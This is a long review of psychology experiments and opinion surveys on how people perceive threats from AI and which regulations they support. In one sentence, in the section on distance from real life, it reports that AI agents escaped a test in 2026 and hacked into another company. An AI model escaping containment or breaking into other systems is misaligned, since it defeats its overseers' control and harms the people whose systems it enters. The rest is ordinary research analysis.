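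It is also unclear whether people see AI as a rival group. Gabbiadini and colleagues point out that AI has no shared history or collective identity, so threat responses to it may be more diffuse than responses to a human group. If so, answers to a threat questionnaire may reflect a vague unease, and the two kinds of threat may be less distinct in people's minds than in the theory.

The experiments measure effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that 58% of one group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the description had no effect. At a d of 0.5, 69% do.

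### Robots that look human and robots that disobey

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) tested whether robots seem more threatening when they look more like people. They reasoned that people want their own group to be distinct from others, so a robot that could pass for a person should trouble them more than one that is obviously a machine. In their first study, 182 people each saw pictures of one type of robot: mechanical robots, such as a wheeled vehicle; humanoids, which have a humanlike body but are plainly machines; or androids, which closely resemble people. On a seven-point scale of damage to humans and their identity, androids averaged 3.23, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19. The difference between androids and mechanical robots was about 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

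In the second study, 51 students rated all three types of robot. They again rated androids highest for damage, and also highest for blurring the line between humans and machines (4.47, compared with 1.73 for mechanical robots).

The results support the idea that a human appearance makes robots more troubling, but they don't show which worry it raises. The damage scale averaged four statements: that the robot lessens the value of human existence, that it could harm relations between people, that someone could easily use it for evil, and that it will soon control humans. These cover distinctiveness, misuse and loss of control, but not jobs. An android could have raised the average by making people fear impostors who would cheat them, without making anyone feel less special.

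Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, varied how independent robots seemed rather than how they looked, and measured the two kinds of threat separately. Participants in the US watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The researchers presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. This is an unusually direct way to raise the fear of losing control.

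Viewers of the autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater realistic threat (to jobs, resources and safety) and a greater threat to human identity and distinctiveness. A manipulation aimed at control therefore increased both kinds of perceived threat.

There are at least two explanations. People may feel that being in charge is part of what makes humans special, so a robot that ignores an order threatens both their safety and status. Or they may take disobedience as a sign of intelligence. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* points out that researchers use "autonomy" to mean either a reduction in the user's control or a sophisticated mental faculty. A video of a robot that decides for itself suggests both. The load-balancing program from the electricity network would be a better test because it escapes control without seeming to have a mind.

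The videos of autonomous robots also made viewers more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat statistically accounted for part of this effect, a pattern called mediation, and realistic threat often accounted for more of it. Researchers test for mediation by checking whether the videos' effect on opposition shrinks when they hold viewers' sense of threat constant. But the researchers in this experiment randomly assigned only the videos, not the sense of threat, so some other trait may have made the same people both feel threatened and oppose the research.

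Separating the effects of two kinds of threat is even harder when they are closely related. At a correlation of 0.80, as in the study by Gabbiadini and colleagues, the margin of error on each threat's separate contribution is about two-thirds larger than if the two were unrelated. Złotowski and colleagues' finding that realistic threat mattered more is therefore less secure than their finding that both threats rose.

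Gray and colleagues summarise another study, which found that when robots were humanlike and could outperform people, people saw them as a greater threat to both their economic well-being and human identity, and supported robotics research less.

### An AI that feels and an AI that decides

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* comes closest to varying separately how human and how independent a machine seems. It describes sentience as the capacity to sense and feel, and autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself. In four experiments, 2,702 US adults were given descriptions of a fictional "smart artificial assistant" called Corion, which does calculations and summarises information.

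In the autonomy version, Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on, gave up its calculations and read about wind and heat instead. In the version without autonomy, it stayed off until someone turned it on. In the sentience version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards, while the non-sentient Corion felt nothing.

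Participants then rated how harmful AI could be, for example to future generations, and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI, such as a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second only sentience, and the third and fourth both. The effect sizes for the last two experiments were converted from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Effect on perceived harm (d) | Effect on support for bans (d) |
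|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | 0.28 | 0.12, could be chance |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | 0.24 | No clear effect |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | No clear effect | -0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | 0.11 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, though the effect was small and shrank as the samples grew. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where the text didn't mention whether Corion was autonomous. Readers there inferred autonomy from sentience, rating the sentient Corion much more autonomous than the non-sentient one (d = 1.64). When the text specified both qualities, sentience raised perceived autonomy by only about 0.4, and its effect on perceived harm disappeared.

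The researchers conclude that people may fear a machine that can feel mainly because they assume it will also act on its own. The results fit that explanation well. The researchers also suggest that news coverage after the release of ChatGPT could have changed reactions by the time of the third experiment, and the design can't rule this out.

The paper's main result is that sentience had larger effects than autonomy, with an average d of 0.90 against 0.70. But those averages cover seven outcomes, including whether participants thought Corion had a mind and whether AI deserves moral consideration. In the third and fourth experiments, autonomy had the larger effect on perceived harm, the outcome closest to the fear of losing control.

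A machine's capacity to feel did not, by itself, seem to frighten people. It may still have made them feel less special, because someone can resent a machine that feels joy without thinking it will harm future generations. We can't tell from the harm questions, since they combine both kinds of threat. Other qualities would also test the worry about distinctiveness better than sentience does. The paper cites earlier research in which people felt more threatened when nonhumans had capacities they consider uniquely human than when nonhumans had capacities, such as pain, that chimpanzees and chickens share. A songwriter would probably fear a machine that enjoys a breeze, as a dog does, less than one that writes better songs than she does.

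Two features of the story may also have reduced any fear of Corion. Its disobedience was very mild, since it only swapped arithmetic for reading and nobody tried to switch it off. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Participants may have felt sorry for Corion and therefore less threatened by it.

The experiments were too small to rule out that fear of autonomous AI leads people to support bans (last column of the table). In the first one, perceived harm and support for bans correlated at 0.51. If perceived harm affects support that strongly, an effect of 0.28 on harm should produce an effect of about 0.28 × 0.51 = 0.14 on support, close to the observed 0.12. A study would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, and the first experiment had 254. The fourth experiment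 had nearly enough people, but its effect on harm was so small that the expected effect on support was only about 0.06.

### A nine-second video

Gabbiadini and colleagues measured both kinds of threat and found that only one of them changed. They showed 138 people, nearly all Italian, a nine-second video of a basketball going into a hoop. Some participants believed a professional video maker had produced it, and others believed an AI system had. In the high-quality version, both groups saw the same video, so only the label differed. In the low-quality version, the AI video showed a physically impossible shot, while the human one was shaky and pixelated.

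All participants then rated five statements about realistic threat, including one that AI is causing more job losses, and five about identity threat, including one that AI is "threatening human uniqueness". The AI label raised identity threat from 3.53 to 4.20 on a seven-point scale (d of about 0.45). Its effect on realistic threat was smaller (d of about 0.2) and could be due to chance.

We would expect this result if the worry about human distinctiveness had its own trigger. A machine that makes a convincing video does something that people used to do, but a basketball clip gives people no new reason to think that AI will seize power. The errors made no clear difference to either threat, which is a little surprising because an impossible shot should reassure people that human video makers are still better. Perhaps the word "AI" matters more than the quality of the video, although the researchers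 caution that the two kinds of bad video weren't equivalent.

Other figures in the study suggest that the two threats are less separate than they first appear. They correlated at 0.80 across participants, and random error in people's answers lowers a correlation. Dividing 0.80 by the square root of the product of the two scales' alphas (0.82 and 0.87) corrects for this error and gives about 0.95. In this sample, then, a person who felt a strong identity threat almost always felt a strong realistic threat too.

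Finding a clear effect on one scale and an unclear one on another doesn't prove that the effects differ, and Gabbiadini and colleagues don't report a test of the difference. By a rough calculation from their figures, the difference is about 0.25 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The label probably raised identity threat more than realistic threat, but the true gap could be tiny.

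The way the researchers chose their final sample adds to the uncertainty. Of the 175 people who completed enough of the questionnaire, they removed 37 who gave the wrong answer when asked whether an AI or a human had made the video. Removing people after random assignment can leave groups that already differed before the experiment. For instance, if people with a low opinion of AI were more likely to forget or disbelieve the AI label, those left in the AI group would think more highly of AI than the comparison group.

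The label had no clear direct effect on whether people intended to use AI tools. When the researchers considered several reactions together, including both kinds of threat, only intergroup anxiety (discomfort at the thought of dealing with another group) predicted lower intentions. Someone can therefore feel that AI diminishes human uniqueness and still use it, perhaps because everyone else at work does.

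### What people call human after reading about AI

People may also respond to a capable machine by changing their idea of what makes humans special. Social psychologists call this social creativity. A group that loses its lead on one quality starts to value that quality less or another quality more. The songwriter could still see humans as special by deciding that skill with melody was never what mattered in a song, or that what matters is having lived through the heartbreak it describes.

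*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, published in 2025, reports three experiments with 920 people in China that found the first response. Participants read either that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act, or that robots still had little agency, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example. They then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

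In the first experiment, agency ratings averaged 4.65 among the 80 people who read about capable robots, 5.20 among the 80 who read about weak ones (d = 0.59), and 5.01 among another 80 who read nothing. The second experiment, with 350 people, found a similar drop, and "distinctiveness threat" rose from 4.09 to 5.10 on a seven-point scale. A third experiment, with 330 people, raised this threat directly by saying that robots' behaviour was enough to show that they have humanlike agency. Agency ratings fell again, but only by about 0.24 standard deviations, although distinctiveness threat rose by 1.39.

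None of the three experiments measured realistic threat. A text about machines that plan and think could easily have raised fears about jobs or control as well, so it's unclear whether only identity threat changed. The study's measure of distinctiveness threat, adapted from Ferrari and colleagues, isn't clearly a measure of worry. Its three statements are about differences between humans and machines becoming "increasingly flimsy", about wondering what those differences are, and about robots blurring the boundary. An enthusiast who looks forward to merging with machines could strongly agree with all three.

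Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found in 2023 that people who read an article about advances in AI rated qualities that people think AI lacks, such as having beliefs or a personality, as more essential to being human. Their ratings of qualities that people share with AI, such as logic, memory and language, didn't change. Nearly 5,000 people took part in the experiments, which Santoro and Monin summarised for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The comparison groups read about another topic, such as trees, or read nothing.

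| | Santoro and Monin | *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Read about another topic or nothing | Read about weak robots, or nothing in one experiment |
| Abilities that machines share | No change | Less essential to humans |
| Abilities that machines lack | More essential to humans | No change |
| Date of the texts | Before ChatGPT was widely known | Named ChatGPT as an example |

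To explain the difference on the shared abilities, the Chinese researchers suggest that earlier studies asked about things machines have long done, such as calculating or detecting sounds, which people rated as unimportant to humanity from the start. That doesn't fit Santoro and Monin's list very well, because its logic and language are close to the thought and communication on the Chinese researchers' list.

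Their second reason is more convincing. In the two experiments that asked about feelings and personality, both groups read about robots. Reading about any robot, even a vacuum cleaner, may be enough to make people stress human feelings. If so, both groups would have done so equally. The one experiment with a group that read nothing didn't ask about feelings.

The rating scales may account for more of the disagreement than either reason. Santoro and Monin asked participants how essential a quality is to being human. Participants in the Chinese experiments rated whether it is more essential for humans or for robots, so a change in their view of robots can move their answers. Suppose a woman thinks planning is essential to humans and has never thought of it as important for a robot. If she reads about ChatGPT and decides that planning is essential for robots too, her answer on the Chinese scale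 moves from near 7 towards the middle, although she values human planning as much as before. Her answer to Santoro and Monin's question would stay the same, as their participants' answers about shared abilities did.

If that is right, the Chinese result shows more about how people see robots than about how they redefine humanity. It doesn't affect Santoro and Monin's main finding, that people put more weight on traits machines still seem to lack. People who do this may stop feeling that human distinctiveness is threatened, at least until a machine seems to have beliefs and a personality too. Participants read the articles before most people had talked to a chatbot, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether regular users still feel threatened.

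### Distance from real life

None of these experiments raised realistic threat without also raising identity threat. Autonomous robots raised both, and so did humanlike robots that outperform people. Perhaps losing control of a machine always hurts people's pride, but the result may also come from the materials, nearly all of which feature a robot or assistant that seems to have a mind.

A better experiment would compare the runaway load-balancing program with the library's obedient poetry machine and ask participants separate questions about jobs, control, misuse and human uniqueness. If the program raised only worries about control and the poetry machine only worries about uniqueness, the two kinds of worry would have separate causes.

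Any such experiment would still be brief. Reading a page about Corion greatly changed people's view of Corion, by more than three standard deviations for autonomy, but barely changed their view of AI. People's general opinions may be firm, or a single invented assistant may be weak evidence about AI as a whole. Repeated contact with real systems could have a larger or smaller effect. Gray and colleagues cite research in which people felt less threatened by robots as they came to trust them. They also cite a study of hotel employees who had recently started working alongside robots. Those employees felt both threats more strongly when they thought the robots had greater advantages over people at the job.

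Real events may affect people in ways that stories can't. Participants knew or could guess that Corion was invented, whereas the AI agents that escaped a test in 2026 and hacked into another company were real. The participants were also a narrow group. The US adults who read about Corion came from Prolific, a crowdwork platform, and 79% of those who watched the basketball video were women. All of them rated their own feelings, often minutes after reading a text that made the researchers' interest fairly obvious.

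Many experiments also measure outcomes other than policy views. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports a series of experiments, with 161 to 400 people each, in which making robots seem more threatening made people less willing to help others. In one, participants wrote letters of encouragement to people in need. The researchers varied threat only as high or low, so the results can't show whether fear for jobs, safety or identity was responsible.

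Gabbiadini and colleagues asked about people's own use of AI. Złotowski and colleagues asked about support for robotics research, and the Corion experiments asked about bans, but opposing a field of research is different from supporting a particular law. A person who feels diminished by AI might want labels on generated songs, while someone who fears losing control of AI might want the power to shut down a data centre. None of these experiments asked participants to choose between such measures.

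## Which worries go with support for which policies

People who tell pollsters they want AI regulated may have different laws in mind, depending on what worries them. The table lists measures that would address each worry, along with a second worry that some of those measures could ease.

| Worry | Measures that address it | Second worry they could ease |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | Labels on AI-made work, rules that reserve authorship for humans, limits on AI companions, refusing AI legal personhood | Misuse, because labels also expose deepfakes |
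| Job | Retraining, taxes on automation | Distinctiveness, if a tax keeps people in work that gives them standing |
| Misuse | Liability for harm, criminal penalties | Loss of control, because a company that must pay for harm has reason to keep its systems in check |
| Loss of control | Safety tests, licences, pauses, powers to shut systems down | Misuse, because tests can also catch a system that would help someone build a weapon |

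Legal personhood would let an AI system own property or go to court in its own name, as a company can. A tax on automation would make replacing workers with machines more expensive for firms. Liability rules determine who pays for harm. A licensing law would require companies to get a permit before they build or release a powerful system.

One measure can ease two worries, so support for it is weak evidence of which worry is behind it. A voter who wants labels on AI-generated content may care about human songwriting, or may have been fooled by a fake video. If worries lead people to support particular measures, each worry should be linked more strongly to the measures that address it than to other measures. To test this, researchers need a separate score for each worry and separate questions about the measures. Most studies so far have one score for worry and one or two for policy.

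### Perceived risk and support for slowing or banning AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. The survey was a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), run by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, to track how Americans see AI systems.

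The study's risk score is the average of people's ratings of four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement is that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The others are that robots or AIs may be harmful to the respondent personally, to people in the US and to future generations.

There are two policy scores, each also an average. The first covers slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation. The second covers bans on smarter-than-human artificial general intelligence, data centres large enough to train it, and sentience in robots or AIs.

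A rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for the bans. In the original units, each additional point on perceived risk went with about half a point more support for slowing AI and 0.6 points more for the bans. These figures control for demographics, politics, exposure to AI and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. Those factors alone explained 28% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 20% for the bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

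So people who think AI is dangerous are much more likely to want restrictions. But the risk score covers several worries. Three of its four statements specify who might be harmed but not how. The translator who is losing clients, the father who fears a cloned voice and an engineer who fears runaway software could all strongly agree that AI may harm them personally. The extinction statement, like Quinnipiac's question about human survival, covers both misuse and loss of control. The score mixes these three worries and mostly misses the songwriter's, since a moving song isn't obviously harmful. The songwriter might score low on all four statements and still want labels.

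Bullock and colleagues say that the score mostly concerned "perceived safety" and suggest that Americans worry about AI making critical errors, but none of the statements mentions errors. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, the average answer was 5.07 on harm to future generations and 3.86 on extinction, so the typical respondent expected harm but slightly doubted that AI would cause extinction.

The measure of trust in AI companies may partly capture worry about losing control of AI. It averages three questions, one of which asked whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it. Answering no expresses something very close to that worry, but the analysis counts it as distrust of companies. People who trusted the companies less were more supportive of slowing AI (a coefficient of -0.14), and fear of losing control may explain some of that link.

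The ban score also combines different kinds of policy. Bans on smarter-than-human AI and large data centres belong in the loss-of-control row of the table, while a ban on sentience could belong in the distinctiveness row. The alpha for the three bans is 0.79, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56, so people who back one ban tend to back the others, but not always. Separate results for each ban would have shown whether the same people want them for the same reasons.

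Some of the link between risk and bans may come from a habit of agreeing with statements, since agreeing with any of those statements raises the score. The score for slowing AI includes one reversed statement, which may partly explain why its link with risk is weaker. The habit does appear in the answers. The Sentience Institute reports that 71% supported regulation that slows AI and 37% agreed with a statement opposing it, so at least 8% must have agreed with both.

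Respondents also answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show whether their worries or their policy views came first. People may want a ban because they expect harm, or they may say AI is harmful because they already dislike it.

### Bans on sentient AI

In the best-known AIMS result, 69.5% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). At first sight, this looks like evidence of worry about human distinctiveness. The same supplement also measured support for other bans.

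| Proposed ban | Support |
|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 72% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| Sentience in robots or AIs | 70% |
| Data centres that could train smarter-than-human AI | 64% |
| Smarter-than-human artificial general intelligence | 63% |

The three bans on mixing or matching human nature got six to nine points more support than the two on building very powerful systems. Someone who feared only runaway machines would have more reason to ban data centres than to ban people with implants. This is some evidence that many people want to keep humans distinct. But the survey didn't define hybrids or enhanced humans, so respondents may have pictured villains from films.

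The Sentience Institute suggests that people may be responding to threats to human distinctiveness by trying to reserve for humans a faculty they see as human. Such threats might also provoke fears that AI will escape human control. The institute considers two other explanations, a general sense that all advanced AI is risky and a preference for the status quo. The supplement did not ask about distinctiveness, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

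People might also want the ban for the sake of the machines, but compassion is unlikely to be the main motive. The AIMS policy questions drew partly on a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050 because such consciousness could create new forms of suffering. In the supplement, 68% agreed that we must not cause unnecessary suffering to language models if they develop the capacity to suffer. However, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) combined support for the bans on sentience, enhanced humans and hybrids into one score, and people who scored higher tended to be less concerned about how AIs are treated.

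Support for these bans rose with the sense that AI is threatening and with a score for existential risk. One statement in that score, that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems (reverse-scored), comes close to measuring worry about losing control. Pauketat and colleagues averaged it with statements about extinction and the importance of AI safety, so its own link with support for the bans is unknown. Belief that AIs should be subservient to humans had no clear link with support for the bans, which slightly weakens the view that people back them to keep humans above machines.

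The 69.5% also depends on context. The figure was 61.5% in the main AIMS survey of the same year and 57.7% in 2021. The main survey presents AI mostly as a moral question and the supplement presents it as a question of safety, so eight points of the support in 2023 may come from the rest of the survey's content. The supplement's percentages also exclude people with no opinion.

A later survey found much less support for a ban. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 825 US adults in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. Most (59%) agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience, and 14% disagreed. However, only 31% agreed with government bans, while 41% disagreed. Excluding respondents who took neither side, 43% supported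 bans, far below the AIMS figure.

Even if everyone who wanted a ban thought such AI was more dangerous, about another 28% of the public thought so too but didn't back a ban. Many of them probably preferred milder rules, since 66% wanted regulation immediately. Support was higher for developers choosing never to build such systems (41% agreed and 31% disagreed) than for governments forbidding them.

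The 59% can't be attributed to one worry either. Respondents may have assumed that a machine that feels will also act on its own, as many readers of the Corion story did. They may have thought of jobs, since a majority of them believed AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether respondents supported rules out of concern for humans, concern for the AI systems or general caution.

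A correlation between the danger and ban questions would at least show whether the answers go together, but its margin of error would be about 0.14. Each person saw a random seven of 14 statements, so only about 190 people should have seen both.

### Values, politics and support for rules

People's values can shape what they worry about and what they want governments to do. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults in April and May 2021, before ChatGPT, for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They asked about AI in general and six uses of it, including policing, medical diagnosis and weapons. They also measured four values: individualism (people should look after themselves without interference), egalitarianism (groups should be more equal), a general dislike of risk, and scepticism about new technology and the people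 who develop it.

All four were important in explaining attitudes to AI. People who expected AI to benefit them or society were more supportive of using it, but no more supportive of governing it. The analysis assumes that values shape opinions about AI and not the reverse, which seems reasonable for values people held long before they thought about AI.

People's political values make it harder to interpret a link between a worry and support for a policy. An egalitarian may worry about job losses and also favour regulation of most industries. Worry about jobs would then go with support for AI rules even if the worry had no influence on that support.

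Comparing political groups can reveal little about which worries go with support for which policies, as British data show. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), written for the British Social Attitudes series, compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. The left was more worried about job losses from every use of AI for which the survey listed that concern, including robotic care assistants (62% against 44%) and driverless cars (60% against 47%). The left was also more worried about discrimination by AI that decides who is eligible for welfare (23% against 8%).

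Yet similar shares of the two groups, 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right, said that laws prohibiting some uses of AI and guiding the rest would make them more comfortable with it. Among the whole public, the share was 72%, up from 62% in 2023.

Groups that differ moderately in how much they worry about jobs can have similar levels of support for laws, even if people with that worry are much more likely to want laws. Across the seven uses of AI, the gap in job worry between left and right averages about 12 points. If people with the job worry were 20 points more likely than others to want laws, which would be a strong link, this gap would produce a difference in support of only 2.4 points (20% of 12). Similar support on the left and right therefore doesn't show that job worry has little to do with wanting laws.

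Sippy and colleagues also ran a regression on support for laws and for approval by a regulator, using politics, income, age, education, ethnicity and digital skills as predictors. Income and digital skills mattered more than politics. The regression did not include the worries, although the same people had ticked them earlier in the survey.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each participant picked one proposal for regulating AI from each of nine pairs. The proposals varied randomly in three ways: whether they aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

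Participants chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred rules made by government over rules made by firms, and international over national rules, but each of these preferences was about a quarter as large. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly than others did, but differed less from them on who should write the rules and at what level.

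The randomisation shows that a safety aim makes a proposal more popular, but not that seeing AI as risky causes the stronger preference, because the researchers could not randomly assign people's opinions. The risk measure is also a single question, with answers from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and is even less specific than the four AIMS statements. The safety proposals offered protection "against AI harms", which could mean layoffs, scams or rogue systems.

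The study separates worries most usefully by comparing three areas: the workplace, policing and warfare. In policing and warfare, participants preferred government rules to rules written by firms, but in the workplace they had no clear preference. Their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. Support therefore depends on the area and the type of rule, and people seem to consider who could enforce it.

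Participants also said how they expected AI to affect them personally in each area. In all three, people who expected worse effects had a stronger preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compare these groups one area at a time. A single regression with all three expectations could show whether pessimism about work makes people want safety rules mainly for work, or for policing and warfare as well. That would come close to testing whether the worry is specific to jobs or more general.

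The paper reports that support for regulation didn't differ between occupations, and interprets this as a sign that concern about job losses is widespread. An equally good explanation is that people want regulation for other reasons. The two explanations can't be distinguished without a measure of worry about job losses.

### Heavy users worry less and want as much oversight

Worry does not appear to be the main reason people want government action on AI. The Public Record includes 2,717 people who use AI every day both at work and in private life, a group that makes up about 6% of Americans. They were less worried than the public about each of the 20 harms listed, yet 74% of them said government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone. Anthropic also reports that their preferences were nearly identical to the public's in eight specific areas of government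 action.

A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. In the same survey, the share worried about job loss was 16 points lower among people who used AI daily at work than among non-users, as was the share worried about dependency. If worry follows a bell curve, a 16-point gap is about 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose heavy users are that much less worried than the public, and that support falls by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation drop in worry, as in AIMS. Support among heavy users should then be about 64%, ten points below the actual figure.

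The discrepancy most likely arises because people can want government involved in AI without wanting AI restricted. Someone who wants the state to fund AI research or set technical standards could also say that government should be involved. On the question closest to the AIMS score for slowing, heavy users were markedly less likely to say that AI development should be slowed or stopped, as the calculation predicts. Consistent with this, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that expected benefits increase support for using AI without affecting support for governing it.

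Heavy users are also more often young, male, urban and college-educated than the public, and they trust every institution more, including government. In AIMS, trust in government went with more support for both slowing and banning AI, but the effect was too small to explain a ten-point gap. Trust in AI companies went with less support for slowing AI.

The public's priorities for government action also don't closely match its fears. Job loss was the most common fear, but people most wanted the government to act on privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%). Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three answers, while 27% chose slowing development for safety. Liability is in the misuse row of the table, but many people may support it simply because it makes companies pay.

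### A regression with separate worries

To find out which worry goes with which policy, researchers would have to enter the worries as separate scores in one regression and repeat it for each policy. An invented example shows why a single risk score isn't enough. Suppose people rate their distinctiveness worry, their loss-of-control worry and their support for labels on AI-made songs, and all three ratings are standardised. The two worries correlate at 0.5, and only the distinctiveness worry influences support, with a coefficient of 0.6. Support then correlates with the distinctiveness worry at 0.6. It also correlates with the loss-of-control worry at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but only because the two worries tend to occur together.

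If a researcher averages the two worries into one score, its coefficient will be (0.6 + 0.3) / √3, or 0.52, where √3 is the standard deviation of the sum of the two worries. The coefficient would be the same whether only the loss-of-control worry mattered or both worries mattered equally.

| What influences support for labels | Averaged risk score | Distinctiveness, entered separately | Loss of control, entered separately |
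|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness only | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Loss of control only | 0.52 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both equally | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Like the first column of numbers, the 0.49 and 0.59 in AIMS are compatible with a public that wants bans because it fears runaway machines, fears criminals, or generally dislikes AI.

The full version would have four worries and at least four policies, one from each row of the table that opens this section. The equation for each policy is: support = b₁ × distinctiveness + b₂ × job + b₃ × misuse + b₄ × loss of control, plus control variables and random error. Four policies give 16 coefficients. If worries steer people towards matching policies, b₁ should be largest in the equation for labels, b₂ in the one for retraining, and so on. If only general concern drives support, the four coefficients should be about equal in every equation. Bullock and colleagues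 already use a suitable method, seemingly unrelated regressions, which estimates several equations together and lets researchers test whether a coefficient is larger in one than in another.

A survey of about 850 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.1 if the worries correlate at about 0.48, as they did in Clearer Thinking's data, and together explain 30% of the differences in support. If the worries correlate at 0.8, it would need about 2,100 people. Several of the surveys above were larger than that.

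Careful measurement matters more, because a regression can attribute part of a poorly measured worry's influence to a well-measured one. In the invented example, if half the variation in the distinctiveness score is random error, which could easily happen with a single vague question, and the loss-of-control score is accurate, the coefficient for distinctiveness falls from 0.60 to 0.36. Loss of control gets a coefficient of 0.17 although it has no influence at all. Pollsters have many established questions about AI taking over and hardly any about feeling less special, so a hasty study would probably understate the influence of distinctiveness worries and overstate that of loss-of-control worries.

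The choice of controls can also reverse the direction of an association. In AIMS, people who trusted the government more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of -0.28 on the single question about trust). They also tended to trust AI and the companies that make it. Once the regression held those kinds of trust and perceived risk constant, trust in government went with slightly more support for slowing AI (0.08). The association between a worry and support for a policy could reverse in the same way, so researchers should report the simple correlations as well. They should also measure values such as egalitarianism.

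None of these studies runs that regression. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) partly makes up for this with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links two answers directly only if they remain related after accounting for the other answers. It found that support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought existing EU regulation was appropriate. This explains little, since people who think the current rules are too weak will naturally want stronger ones. Among people who saw AI as a risk, concerns about different subjects were closely linked, which suggests that a regression would need one of the larger samples to separate them.

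The AIMS supplement could partly answer this, because its data are public and include a question about whether humanity will be able to control powerful AI, as well as separate questions about each ban. Researchers could check whether people who doubt human control are especially keen to ban large data centres, or just as keen to ban robot-human hybrids. They would need a new survey to do the same for the distinctiveness worry.

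## Experiments with messages about AI

Researchers have run randomised experiments with messages about AI to find out what happens when a campaign deliberately raises one worry. Someone who reads about runaway AI might worry less about scams, because scams look small by comparison, or more, because AI as a whole now looks dangerous. A regression with separate worries would show which worries are associated with support for which policies, but not these effects.

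### The distraction claim

Critics of talk about extinction often say that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which discusses that editorial, also cites critics in the *Washington Post* who complained of an obsession with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would presumably rather discuss future machines than problems with their current products, such as biased hiring tools.

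Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text each, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about present harms such as biased decisions, or five about benefits, and a fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

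Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading no headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 |
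| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31, could be chance |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12, could be chance |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14, could be chance |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36, could be chance |
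| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | -0.42, borderline |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11, could be chance |

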